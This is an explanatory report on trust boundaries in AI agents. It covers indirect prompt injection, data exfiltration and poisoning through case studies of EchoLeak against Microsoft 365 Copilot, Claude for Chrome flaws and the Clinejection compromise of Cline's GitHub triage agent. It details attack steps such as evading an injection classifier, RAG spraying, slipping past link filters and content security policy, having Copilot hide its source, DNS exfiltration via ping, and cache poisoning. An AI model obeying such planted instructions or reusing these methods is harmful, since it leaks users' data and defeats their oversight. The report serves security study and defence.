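# Trust boundaries in AI agent systems: hostile peer agents, data exfiltration and data poisoning

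## What a trust boundary is and how delegation moves it

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools, reading outside content and acting on the results. People use agents to sort mail, write and run code, and pay bills. Agents need permissions from the user to do this, such as access to a mailbox, a password, or the right to run commands on a computer. These permissions are the agent's delegated authority. The principal is the person, organisation or program on whose authority an action takes place.

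Much of what an agent reads comes from somebody other than its principal. Web pages, incoming mail, search results and replies from other companies' agents all pass through the same model that picks the next tool to call. If a stranger's text changes that choice, the stranger is steering a program that holds the user's permissions. Attackers who manage this mostly either take data out of the system (exfiltration) or put false or hostile data into it (poisoning). Well before there were agents, computer security called the place where such things go wrong a trust boundary.

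### A line through a program

A trust boundary is a point where data, commands or authority pass between parties that merit different degrees of trust. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* gives as examples the boundary between the public internet and a private network, and the boundary between two processes on one machine. Calls that cross a trust boundary often need authentication (checking who is calling) and authorisation (checking whether the caller may do what it requests). Data may need validation to cross, or may not be allowed to cross at all.

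When a visitor types a product name into an online shop's search box, the shop's server builds a command around it in SQL, the language that most databases use, and sends the command to the database under the server's own rights. The trust boundary lies between the visitor and the server, because anyone on the internet can type anything into the box. If the server pastes the typed text straight into the command, a visitor can type characters that end the product name early and then add a command of their own. The database runs the visitor's command because it came from the server. This attack is called SQL injection, and parameterised queries prevent it. The server sends the command with a placeholder and sends the typed text separately as the placeholder's value, and the database engine never interprets that value as a command. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be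 worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, reports that SQL injection is now rare in websites, after a decade of break-ins pushed developers towards better defaults.

MITRE's *CWE-501*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, defines a trust boundary violation as the mixing of trusted and untrusted data in one data structure or message. The mixing is harmless by itself, but programmers lose track of which data has been checked, and eventually the program uses data that hasn't been. The definition matters for AI agents because they mix trusted and untrusted data in one structure by design.

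The Shostack + Friends blog post *Why do we call them trust boundaries?* finds a proper definition of the phrase in the 2003 edition of the textbook *Writing Secure Code* and none in the previous edition. It also quotes a narrower term, "security boundary", for a trust boundary that code and data can cross only if a security policy authorises it. A trust boundary need not be enforced in this way, and few of the many trust boundaries in agent systems are.

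### The compiler and the billing file

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) is the classic account of authority being misused at a trust boundary. Hardy calls it a nearly true story, with inessential details changed. It took place about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, and concerns a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a machine can run.

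1. Tymshare kept the compiler in a system directory named SYSX. A user who ran it could name a file to receive optional debugging output.
2. Tymshare's staff wanted statistics on which features of the programming language people used, so they had the compiler record them in a file in SYSX. To make that possible they gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to any file in its own directory.
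3. The company's billing records were in SYSX too. Ordinary users had no right to write there.
4. One user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the place for the debugging output.
5. The compiler passed the name to the operating system with a request to open the file. The operating system found that the compiler had its licence and allowed the write. Debugging output replaced the billing records.

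"Confused deputy" usually means a program that someone tricks into using its legitimate authority to do something they aren't authorized to do themselves.

Identifying the deputy more reliably would have changed nothing here. The operating system knew exactly which program was making the request, and it was the genuine compiler, doing what its programmers wrote it to do. UT Austin's *Confused Deputy*, a set of lecture slides that retells the story with small changes, reduces the access check to whether the compiler may write to the billing file. It may, so the check succeeds. The system needed to check on whose behalf the compiler was writing at that moment, but it had no way to express this. As Hardy explains, the compiler ran with authority from two sources, the user who started it and the licence from the system's owners, and had no means of keeping the two apart.

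Hardy finds problems with the obvious repairs. The compiler could refuse file names in other directories, but people have good reasons to send output there. It could refuse the billing file by name, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and somebody would have to update the compiler for each new one. Tymshare did add a system call that let a program "switch hats" between its two authorities, but some applications soon turned out to need more than two. Hardy favours capabilities, tokens that both identify a file and grant the right to write to it. The user gives the compiler a capability for the debugging file, and the compiler writes to the file that the capability identifies. A user who has no capability for the billing file cannot give the compiler one, so the attack fails before any permission check.

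The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when it was written, but became dangerous when somebody later gave the compiler an extra permission for an unrelated purpose. Connecting another tool to an agent can create the same problem.

### One window for everything

A language model works on a single sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words), called its context window. The software around the model fills the window with the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, descriptions of the available tools and perhaps notes from earlier sessions. The model then produces more text. If that text has the form of a tool call, the software carries out the call, adds the result to the end of the sequence and runs the model again, repeating this loop until the task is finished. Web pages, emails and messages from peer agents (other agents that exchange messages or tasks with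 this one, often under someone else's control) enter the window this way. By the tenth step the window may hold text by a dozen authors, all of it in the same form.

Developers use special tokens to mark where the user's turn or a tool's output begins, and they train the model to give these roles different weight: the developer's instructions outrank the user's, and the model should treat tool output as information, not instructions. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes such labels and delimiters as useful engineering practice but not a hard security boundary. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several universities, attributes the weakness to the single token stream, in which trusted and untrusted text are not separated at the source.

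There is a mathematical version of the point. A model begins by turning each token into a vector, a list of numbers, with the help of one lookup table. The word "send" in the user's request and the word "send" in a stranger's email get the same vector. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, ask how well anything could recover a token's origin from such representations. Let Z be one internal representation, equally likely beforehand to come from trusted or untrusted text. The lowest error rate that any guesser can achieve is

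P = ½ (1 − TV)

where TV is the total variation distance between the two distributions of Z, a number that is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap. With TV at 0 the guesser might as well toss a coin. With TV at 0.9 it still errs 5% of the time. Only complete separation brings the error to zero. The proof goes on to show that untrusted text feeds into the same computation that settles tool calls, and that no finite amount of training can cover every way of encoding a message.

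For the raw vectors, the overlap follows directly from the shared vocabulary, but Pant and colleagues only assume it for the deeper layers, where the model has already mixed in the surrounding text and the role markers. The theorem rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't estimate how often a given model will fail. It also doesn't apply to designs that process trusted and untrusted text separately, or that let a program outside the model decide on tool calls.

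In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) wrapped the same passages of ordinary web text in each of five role markers and trained a simple classifier to recognise the marker from a model's internal activity. Since the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the marker. They then gave it text that sounded like a user but carried the marker for tool output. Across four models, the classifier put the average probability that this was user text at 76–88%, and the probability that it was tool output never rose above 20%. The models' internal activity therefore reflected the style of a passage more than its label. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent upload a private file, attacks succeeded 2% of the time when the planted command registered least strongly as user text, and 70% when it registered most strongly.

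Models do not obey everything they read. In another test by Ye and colleagues, a standard planted command succeeded in 0–2% of attempts against every model but one, where it succeeded in 26%. But a model can resist familiar attacks without being able to identify who wrote a sentence, and it has no internal equivalent of the parameterised query. David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix, as SQL injection does, and proposes thinking of a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy".

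Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) were the first to see what this would mean for software that reads on a user's behalf, in *Not what you've signed up for*. At the time, "prompt injection" meant users typing hostile prompts into a chatbot themselves. Greshake's group considered an attacker who never touches the chatbot but leaves instructions in material it will later retrieve. They named this indirect prompt injection. The agent follows the planted instructions as if its user had given them.

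Greshake and colleagues tried the attack on Microsoft's Bing Chat, on code-completion tools and on their own applications built around GPT-4. In the Edge browser, Bing Chat could read the page that the user had open, and it followed instructions on that page even when they were invisible to the user. In their classification of delivery routes, an attacker can wait for a search to find a poisoned page, email the text to the victim, trick the user into pasting it, or plant a short instruction that fetches a longer one from elsewhere. They compared processing untrusted text, for a model with retrieval, to executing arbitrary code. They also foresaw injections that copy themselves into a model's memory or spread by email like a worm. The agents of early 2023 were crude, so some of this was more prediction than finding.

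### Where the lines run

Two reviews from 2026 list the trust boundaries of an agent system. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) names seven, starting with the one between user and agent, but does not list the boundary between agents separately. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) includes that boundary but leaves out the one between user and agent. Combining the two lists gives the eight boundaries below.

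| Boundary | What crosses it | What an attacker can do there |
|---|---|---|
| User | Requests, approvals and pasted text; answers on the way back | Trick the user into pasting text that contains instructions |
| Outside content | Web pages, emails, documents, images | Write instructions or falsehoods into any of them |
| Retrieval | Passages that a search of a document store returns | Plant a passage that the search will pick out |
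| Memory | Notes that one session saves and a later session reads | Get a false or hostile note into the store |
| Tool | Descriptions and results coming in; calls and their contents going out | Supply a misleading description or a hostile result, or collect data from the calls |
| Host machine | Commands, files, passwords, network traffic | Get a command run with the rights of the agent's account |
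| Peer agent | Tasks, messages and results in both directions | Pass off instructions as a result, lie, or collect what the agent discloses |
| Registry of tools or skills | Packages, their written instructions and their updates | Publish a hostile package, or change a harmless one after review |

(A skill is a reusable package of instructions, often with code, that teaches an agent a particular job.)

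Two open standards carry much of the traffic at the tool and peer-agent boundaries. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, connects a model to tools and data sources. Anthropic introduced it in 2024, and Granados (2026), in *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, dates its latest version to 28 July 2026. Anyone can write an MCP server, a program that offers tools or data in the standard form, and Chen and colleagues put the number of servers in public registries in the tens of thousands. A2A, the Agent2Agent protocol, lets agents run by different parties exchange tasks and find each other through published agent cards, which describe what each agent can do. Google launched it in April 2025, and the Agentic AI Foundation dates the first stable version to March 2026. Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations* describes the two standards as complementary, with A2A working across organisational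 boundaries and MCP reaching internal tools and data. In August 2026, Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) reported A2A's move to the Agentic AI Foundation, which also hosts MCP.

A common format makes it easy for text to cross a boundary, but it does not guarantee that the text is true or the sender honest. The Model Context Protocol specification advises treating a tool's description of its own behaviour as untrusted unless it comes from a trusted server. It also states that the protocol itself cannot enforce its security principles, which leaves enforcement to whoever builds the application.

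Builders can also leave a gap in a boundary they have almost completely closed. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Claude Code asked for human approval before running many shell commands that could send data to unknown places, but it ran "ping", a command that tests whether another computer is reachable, without asking. To reach a computer by name, ping first has to look up the name over the network. Instructions in a code file led the agent to read secret keys from the developer's machine and put them into the name, so the lookup sent the keys out.

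Researchers have studied some of the eight boundaries more than others. Of the 50 papers that Chen and colleagues reviewed, 17 deal with outside content reaching the agent and 8 with the boundary between agent and tool. Two deal with registries and the supply chain, and both come from neighbouring fields.

### A mailbox, a payment tool and an outside researcher

Suppose Ana runs a small design studio and has an AI assistant. The assistant can read and send mail from her account, use a payment tool connected to the studio's bank, and query a research agent, run by another firm, that looks up companies on the web. Ana asks the assistant to pay this week's invoices and to check any new supplier first.

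Ana's assistant has four trust boundaries. The first is with Ana, who sends it requests. The second is with her mailbox. The mail service may be perfectly reliable, but anybody who knows Ana's address can add text to what it returns. The third is with the research agent, which receives questions and returns answers. The fourth is with the payment tool, which receives an amount and an account number and sends the money. There is also a boundary that Ana never sees, between the research agent and the web pages it reads. Everything that comes in across any of these boundaries ends up in the same context window.

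Suppose Ana receives an email with an invoice from an unknown supplier and a paragraph addressed to her assistant, and the model follows that paragraph. Before, the sender could only send her mail. Now the sender can search her whole mailbox, write to her clients in her name, question the research agent and pay money out of her account. The bank accepts the payment order because it comes from Ana's real assistant with valid credentials, and the operating system at Tymshare accepted the compiler's request for the same reason. David C suggests measuring the danger as the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the tools.

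Like the sender of the email, the research firm could gain access to Ana's mailbox and bank account. She has allowed the firm only to answer questions, but if one of its answers contains an instruction and the assistant follows it, the firm can use both accounts. The author of a web page can do the same if the research agent copies a passage with an instruction into its answer and the assistant obeys. Anyone who writes text that the assistant obeys can use all its permissions, whatever Ana thought she had granted them. Only limits outside the model still hold, such as a cap that the bank places on payments.

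The records will also look normal. Chen and colleagues describe a similar scenario in which a coding agent reads a hostile bug report, leaks the developer's cloud credentials and deletes the project's history. Every step runs under the developer's own privileges, and the logs show a series of legitimate-looking tool calls.

When Ana did her own bookkeeping, the trust boundary lay between a stranger's claim and her money, and her judgement was the check on it. She read the invoice, considered it and decided whether to pay. Delegating the job moves that boundary into the model's context window, where it runs between one stretch of text and the next, and the only check is the model's own sense of who is speaking. Each further delegation extends the outer boundary. By hiring the research agent, Ana has let in text from people whose pages she will never read.

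In an online exchange that David C quotes, Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista propose that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Ana would not give a random correspondent her payment tool, so an assistant reading that correspondent's email should not have it either. This seems right as a default, but it conflicts with the task Ana set. An invoice is an outside message meant to cause a payment, and its account number has to reach the payment tool. Applied strictly, the rule would stop the assistant from doing this task. A looser version needs some way to let the number through while keeping out everything else in the email. Even then, the number might be a criminal's, and an invoice can carry such a number without containing any instruction.

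### Taking data out, putting data in

Ana can therefore be harmed in two ways. If the assistant sends her client list to a stranger, she loses confidentiality. If it accepts a false account number, she loses integrity, which in security means that data are correct and only the right people can change them. STRIDE, a standard checklist of threats that Microsoft recommends to designers, calls these "information disclosure" and "tampering". Exfiltration is a form of information disclosure, and poisoning is a form of tampering.

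To exfiltrate data, an attacker needs a way to send it out. Ana's assistant offers several, and some are easy to overlook. It can send an email, but it can also put data in the reference field on a payment or quote her correspondence in a question to the research agent. To poison data, an attacker needs a way to get false information in and a person or system that will later rely on it. Closing every exit would not protect Ana from a false answer about a supplier, and even if she verified every incoming fact, one successful instruction could still send out the contents of her mailbox.

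Real attacks often combine data poisoning and exfiltration. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses one on the ChatGPT app for Apple computers, whose memory feature stored facts about the user between conversations. The attacker placed instructions in an untrusted document or website, and the app saved them to memory as if they were the user's own preferences. As long as that entry remained, the app sent each new conversation to the attacker's server by loading an invisible image whose web address contained the user's text.

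That attack also had a delay between insertion, when hostile text entered the system in one conversation, and activation, when the text took effect in later ones. Truong-Le and colleagues built their review around this delay. They divide an attack into six stages: someone inserts the content, the agent comes across it, the model interprets it, it triggers an action, it persists or spreads, and defenders detect it and clean up. In some attacks the first four stages take seconds, as when an assistant reads a hostile email and acts on it at once. In others they may take months, and the component that finally acts may never have touched the original document.

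The review covers 98 sources and counts 284 distinct attacks. In 28 of them, outside content takes effect as soon as the agent processes it, which is the textbook form of indirect prompt injection. Another 33 start with text in a tool's description and take effect when the agent selects or calls the tool. Of 34 attacks on memory and retrieval, 31 activate only when the agent later looks up the material. All 19 backdoor attacks wait for a trigger, partly because a backdoor is defined as hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. These counts reflect what researchers have written about and are weak evidence of how often each attack happens to real users.

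The delay makes agents harder to test. Suppose the supplier's email only says that a regular printer has changed banks, and the assistant saves the new account number in its memory. A test that gives the assistant this email and checks for an unauthorised payment will pass. The payment goes out weeks later, when Ana asks the assistant to pay the printer's bill and the email is no longer in the context window.

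## EchoLeak: an email that made Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant for office workers. When an employee asks it a question, it searches the mail, files, internal web pages and Teams chats that the employee has permission to see, and writes an answer from what it finds. People outside the company cannot talk to it, but in January 2025 Aim Labs, the research group of the security firm Aim Security, found that an outsider could steer it by sending an employee an email. When the employee later asked about some routine matter, Copilot retrieved the email together with company documents, followed the instructions in it and sent confidential data to a server the attacker had chosen. Aim Labs named the vulnerability EchoLeak.

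*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) is Aim Labs' own account. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack from public material, without running it. Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January and, according to SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025), withheld the details until Microsoft had dealt with it. Reddy and Gujral date the first repairs to April and the full fix to May. Microsoft made the fix on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install.

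The details came out on 11 June 2025 under CVE-2025-32711, the flaw's number in CVE, the public register of software flaws. In its entry, reproduced in Lutra Security's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025), Microsoft calls the flaw "AI command injection" and scores its severity at 9.3 out of 10. The score is high because the attack works over the internet and the attacker needs no account.

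Microsoft told Aim Labs that no customers were affected, and Reddy and Gujral found no report of anyone using the flaw outside a demonstration. Microsoft's assurance depends on its own records, and outsiders cannot easily check it because a victim would have seen a normal answer with, at most, a broken image in it.

### From the inbox to the attacker's server

Microsoft's first safeguard was a classifier, a model trained to detect and block prompt injections before they reach Copilot. Aim Labs got past it by addressing the instructions to the human recipient and never mentioning AI or Copilot. Ravia blames a shortage of realistic training examples. More examples would probably be of limited help, because the same request to gather project files can be an attack or normal office mail, depending on who sent it and who acts on it.

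Next, Copilot had to pick the email out of a full mailbox. Ravia assumes, without being sure, that Copilot searches by meaning. In such a search an encoder turns each passage into a vector, and the system returns the passages whose vectors point in nearly the same direction as the question's. The usual measure is cosine similarity,

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. A short email has one vector, so only a few questions come close to it. Aim Labs therefore wrote a very long email, which the system would cut into chunks, and headed each part as a guide to a different everyday topic, such as leave or the induction of new staff. The same instructions stood under every heading. Ravia calls this "RAG spraying", after retrieval-augmented generation, the technique of fetching documents for a model to answer from.

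Aim Labs also tested a subtler method, randomly changing characters in a text, on one of OpenAI's encoders. The changes lowered the text's similarity to the original to as little as 0.7, less than the similarity between "Greeting card messages" and "Exploring philosophy of science". In principle, an attacker could use such changes to scatter copies of one instruction across the whole embedding space, if the model could still process them correctly. Aim Labs did not need this method because the plain headings worked well enough.

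No safeguard stopped an outsider's email from entering the same context window as internal documents. Reddy and Gujral say this violated least privilege, the principle that a program should have only the access its current task requires.

The email contained a request for the most sensitive information in Copilot's context, which could include the chat history and whatever Copilot had fetched to answer the employee's question. Copilot had read those files with the employee's permissions, and every permission check had correctly succeeded, as it did for the compiler at Tymshare. Ravia makes a similar comparison to a Unix program that runs with its owner's rights no matter who starts it. He calls the fault an "LLM Scope Violation", meaning that instructions from an untrusted source make the model use trusted data in its context without the user's explicit consent. He treats the email's reference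 to material outside itself as the warning sign. But a client who writes "please send me the figures we discussed" also refers to outside material, so a filter that looks for this sign would have to distinguish ordinary requests from attacks.

Copilot could not send email, so the data had to leave in a web address. An address can carry any text after the site's name, and the site's server records all of it. Aim Labs first had Copilot include a link in its answer, with the stolen data in the address, for the employee to click. Copilot removed links to outside sites from its answers, but its filter recognised only the most common way of writing a link in Markdown, the notation Copilot uses for formatting. The filter missed links written with a label in the sentence and the address further down.

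To remove the need for a click, Aim Labs had Copilot write an image in the same form, since browsers load images automatically. The page's content security policy, which lists the sites from which the browser may load content, blocked images from the attacker's server. The list did include several Microsoft services, so the researchers searched them for one that would fetch any address on request. A SharePoint service did so, but only after the employee had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. A Teams service that prepares previews of web content did not require this step. The browser requested the image from Teams, which then sent the attacker's server a request whose address contained the data.

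Copilot usually names the documents it used for an answer, and seeing the email among them might have made the employee suspicious. The email therefore included a request that its reader never mention it, supposedly for compliance reasons, and Copilot did not name it as a source. The attack is "zero-click" in the sense that the employee did not have to open the email or click on anything, but they did have to ask Copilot a question, as employees routinely do.

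### Closing the ways out

Data could also leave by routes other than Teams. An exfiltration channel is any action by the agent, or by the software that displays its output, whose effects an outsider can observe. The main kinds of channel require different measures to close.

| Channel | How the data leaves | What closes it | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links | In the address, when the user clicks | Removing links to outside sites, or showing the full address first | Quick access to sources on the web |
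| Images and previews | In the address, when the software loads them | Loading images only from sites that cannot pass requests on | Pictures and charts from elsewhere |
| Tool calls | In a search query, a page request or a payment reference | A fixed list of destinations, or approval of each call | Open-ended research, or time |
| Messages | In an email, a chat or a question to a peer agent | Letting the agent write drafts only, or write only to known contacts | Replies while the user is away |
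| Shared files | In a document, folder or code repository that outsiders can read | Letting the agent write only to private places | Joint work on documents |

Safe lists of approved destinations are hard to draw up. Reddy and Gujral recommend allowing only a company's own sites, without wildcards that admit every address under a domain. But that rule would still allow Teams, a Microsoft site that would fetch an address a stranger had composed. They also recommend a stronger measure, a signed image proxy. The application attaches a cryptographic signature to each image address it has approved, and an intermediate server loads only addresses with a valid signature. A model that writes a new address cannot sign it, so the request fails. The drawback is that Copilot could no longer show an image that the application had not approved in advance.

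Other defences inspect outgoing data. A scanner can look for passwords or card numbers in an answer, but an attacker can ask the model to encode them first, and a client's name or a planned takeover doesn't look like a secret. Reasoning rather than testing, Reddy and Gujral rate this kind of monitoring as insufficient against EchoLeak and human approval as effective against almost every step of the attack. The rating for human approval seems generous, because office software already shows similar dialogs and an employee whom Copilot asked for permission to load an image from Teams would very likely have agreed.

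### The lethal trifecta

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about the security of language models, examines EchoLeak in his blog post *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*. He applies what he calls the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. An attacker can steal data from any system that combines all three. Willison considers the attack less novel than Aim Labs does, describing it as an extended version of one already seen in a dozen products.

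Copilot had all three elements, and completely removing any one of them would have stopped the leak. Without private data, Copilot would have had nothing to leak, but its purpose is to answer questions using that data.

Keeping untrusted content out of Copilot would have stopped the email from reaching the model, but it would also have prevented employees from asking what a customer wrote yesterday. Reddy and Gujral suggest a milder rule, under which Copilot answers from internal sources unless the user asks for outside ones. This would have protected someone asking about annual leave, but not someone asking for a summary of the week's mail, since that request still brings the hostile email and the private ones together. The rule also depends on knowing where text came from. If a colleague pastes a supplier's paragraph into an internal report, the system will treat the paragraph as internal.

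They also propose putting tags around outside text and training or instructing the model not to obey anything inside them. Ye and colleagues found that models respond more to a passage's style than to its label, so tags would have given little protection against an email written like an ordinary request.

Blocking the routes by which data could leave would have limited Copilot the least. It could still have read everything and answered in plain text, without images or outside links. Microsoft had tried to block these routes with the link filter and the content security policy, but each left a gap. The trifecta is therefore a sound test of EchoLeak only if "a way out" includes routes that the designers believe they have blocked. Even with every route blocked, the email could still have made Copilot give the employee false information. Some designers limit how many risky abilities an agent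 has at once, as the Rule of Two does, while others keep the abilities and track how data flows between them.

An agent may also have access to private data that nobody meant to give it. ClawBeat's *A single prompt was enough to hijack every AI agent* (2026) describes an attack by Zenity Labs on Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore, a platform for running agents. Zenity injected a prompt into a publicly accessible agent, which used its web tool to get temporary credentials from an internal address and then disclosed them. By default, those credentials gave access to every other agent in the same account and region, including their private conversations. Someone who checked only what the public agent was supposed to read could have concluded that the trifecta was incomplete.

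### Leaks and forged clicks in 2026

In June 2026, after repairing EchoLeak, Microsoft announced another Copilot flaw, CVE-2026-42824, in *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026). The flaw could let an unauthorised attacker obtain information over a network. Microsoft classifies it as command injection, the same category that INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives EchoLeak in *CVE-2025-32711* (2025). Microsoft's brief description doesn't show whether the attacker plants text for the model to read. Gavish (2026), discussing Google's equivalent products in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that indirect prompt injection is not a problem you "solve" and move on from.

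In July 2026, four research teams published attacks on AI agents within about ten days. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, presents the four attacks, one of which used poisoned memory, as cases of the same flaw. Her first case involves Claude for Chrome, a browser extension that lets Anthropic's model act on web pages for the user. This case differs from EchoLeak more than grouping them together suggests.

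The extension has nine built-in tasks, including reading Gmail and changing sales records in Salesforce. The user starts them with a click on the claude.ai website. Browsers mark clicks that come from a script as untrusted, but Ax Sharma of Manifold Security discovered that the extension did not check for this mark. Another extension could therefore forge the click and start a task. According to The Hacker News (2026), the other extension must already be able to run scripts on claude.ai. By default, the user must also approve the task in a dialog box. TechRadar gives the severity as 7.7 with that setting and 9.6 if the user has allowed Claude to act without asking. It also reports that Manifold could still carry out the attack on 7 July, against version 1.0.80.

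In this attack, the model received a genuine built-in task from its own extension, with no hidden text, so even a model that could perfectly tell instructions from data would have carried it out. The fix is an ordinary check of the mark before acting on the click. As in EchoLeak, a party without access to the mailbox gets it read by an agent that has access. An earlier change by Anthropic limited the damage. Until May 2026, other extensions could send Claude their own prompts, but Anthropic restricted them to the nine fixed tasks after researchers disclosed a flaw known as ClaudeBleed.

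A separate flaw in the same extension was closer to EchoLeak. According to VPNCentral's *Claude Chrome extension flaw enabled zero-click prompt injection attacks*, the security firm Koi showed that a malicious website could insert prompts without the user clicking anything, and that an attacker could use them to read files in Google Drive. Anthropic has patched the flaw.

### Injection attempts on the open web

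Researchers devised all these attacks. To find out what other people plant on websites, Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of the October 2025 edition of the public archive Common Crawl. They looked for 3,963 typical phrases, such as commands to ignore earlier instructions, and then removed the many pages that only discuss prompt injection. That left 9,676 pages with instructions meant for a machine, about eight in every million. With two further sources, which scan servers directly, they confirmed 15,387 injections in all.

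Only 13 of the injections tried to exfiltrate data, and 9 of those asked just for the system's standing instructions. About 8,900 tried to disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it produce rubbish, and about 4,100 tried to stop it from reusing personal data or copyrighted text. About 1,500 more promoted a product, a website or a job candidate. Site operators had placed most of the injections on their own pages, often as a defence against bots that collect data.

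Khodayari and colleagues then tested 100 of the injections on 13 models. They placed each injection in four versions of the surrounding page and asked for a summary. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. The rate was 0.6% for closed-source models such as GPT, and reached 8% for small models that received the page as plain text, without the code that shows a passage is hidden. In six runs, a model identified the injection but still followed it. The rates for pages with their full code are low partly because many of those pages were too long for the smaller models to process. The models had no tools, so the test measured whether they would follow an injection when writing a summary, not whether an agent would send out a file.

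Google ran a similar search over several editions of the same archive, using its Gemini model and human reviewers to discard harmless text. The number of malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google didn't publish the counts, so the rise may be from a very small base. It found few attempts at exfiltration, most of them crude, and no significant use of the more advanced methods that researchers published in 2025.

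These searches would probably have missed EchoLeak, because its author avoided the stock phrases they look for and sent it to a private mailbox, which no public archive covers. The counts are useful for learning what website owners write for passing bots, but they provide very little evidence about targeted attacks on companies.

Some prompt injections found on the web are plainly criminal. *Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 report by Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a page selling "military glasses" at a fake discount, with hidden text telling any AI system reviewing the advertisement to approve it. Unit 42 concludes that attackers are now using indirect prompt injection in real attacks, but knows of no confirmed case in which such a page fooled an ad checker in service. By July 2026, Proofpoint, another security company, had found injection tools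 on sale in criminal forums and considered them still experimental. Tarre (2026), in *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools*, reports that they are sold by subscription.

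## Clinejection: a GitHub issue that led to a compromised software release

Cline is an open-source coding agent that programmers install as an extension to their code editor or as a command-line tool. Its code is hosted on GitHub, where anyone with a free account can open an issue, a post that reports a bug or asks for a feature. On 21 December 2025, Cline's developers added a triage agent, built on Anthropic's Claude, to read each new issue and write a first reply. In February 2026, someone published an unauthorised version of Cline under Cline's name, using a publishing token that had almost certainly leaked through that agent.

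Adnan Khan found the flaw in late December, reported it to Cline on 1 January, and describes it in *Clinejection* (2026). Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) confirms his analysis and describes what went wrong afterwards.

### From an issue title to a publishing token

The triage agent ran on GitHub Actions, a service that starts a temporary computer, carries out a list of steps called a workflow and then discards the computer. Cline's settings allowed any GitHub user to start the triage workflow by opening an issue, and allowed the agent to run shell commands. The issue's title went straight into the agent's prompt. From there, Khan worked out this route:

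1. The attacker opens an issue whose title mentions a fault and adds that the agent has to install a helper package before it can go on.
2. The agent installs the package. Its address seems to belong to Cline's own repository, but GitHub also accepts such an address for code in a stranger's copy of the repository. The package contains a script that runs on installation, so the attacker's code runs without the model ever reading it.
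3. That code attacks the cache, where workflows keep files to avoid downloading them again. No workflow can overwrite an existing entry, but GitHub deletes the least recently used entries when the cache grows past 10 GB. The code adds junk until the genuine entries disappear, then stores altered files under their names.
4. At about 2 a.m. UTC, the nightly workflow fetches the altered files from the cache and runs them. This workflow publishes a test version of Cline every night, so it holds the publishing tokens.
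5. The attacker's code sends the tokens out.

Khan tried the first two steps on a copy of the repository, and Claude Opus 4.5 installed the package every time. The third step became much easier on 20 November 2025, a month before Cline added the agent, when GitHub began trimming oversized caches immediately instead of once a day. This lets an attacker replace the files within a single run.

Anyone with the tokens for Cline's nightly test versions could also publish a finished release. The two shops for editor extensions, the VS Code Marketplace and OpenVSX, tie a token to a publisher, and Cline published its test and finished versions under one identity. On npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, a token can be tied to one package, but Cline used the same package for both.

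Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, traced the real attack through a public archive of GitHub activity. On 28 January an account called "glthub-actions", with an l in place of the first i, opened issue 8904 with a title of the kind Khan had described. About five minutes later it closed the issue and changed the title to "user error". The attacker copied the method from tests Khan had left in a public repository, twelve days before Khan published anything. Between 31 January and 3 February, Cline's nightly workflow failed several times in a way that Khan recognised as a side effect of his own cache-poisoning tool. Some of the attacker's scripts are gone, so the link between issue 8904 and the stolen token has to be inferred, though the inference is strong.

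### Eight hours on npm

Khan tried to reach Cline on four dates and received only a ticket number. On 9 February he published his findings, and within 30 minutes Cline had removed the triage workflow and begun to replace its tokens. The next day an anonymous correspondent told Khan that they had working tokens for npm and OpenVSX. He told Cline, which replied that it had revoked everything and found no unauthorised releases. But the stolen npm token still worked. Someone at Cline had deleted the wrong token, and npm's management page then showed no active tokens.

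On 17 February at 3:26 a.m. Pacific time, the attacker used it to publish version 2.3.0 of the command-line tool. The program itself was byte-for-byte identical to version 2.2.3. The attacker had only added an instruction to install OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that runs on a user's own computer with broad access to files and commands.

The security company StepSecurity flagged the release 14 minutes later, according to *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026), which puts the number of downloads at about 4,000. The number of people affected is different, since an automated build system can download the same package many times. Cline published a clean version, 2.4.0, at 11:23 a.m., marked 2.3.0 as deprecated seven minutes later and revoked the right token. Deprecation only warns people who install a version, and 2.3.0 was still available for download when Endor Labs wrote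 *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw*. The editor extensions, which Khan says have about five million installs, were not affected.

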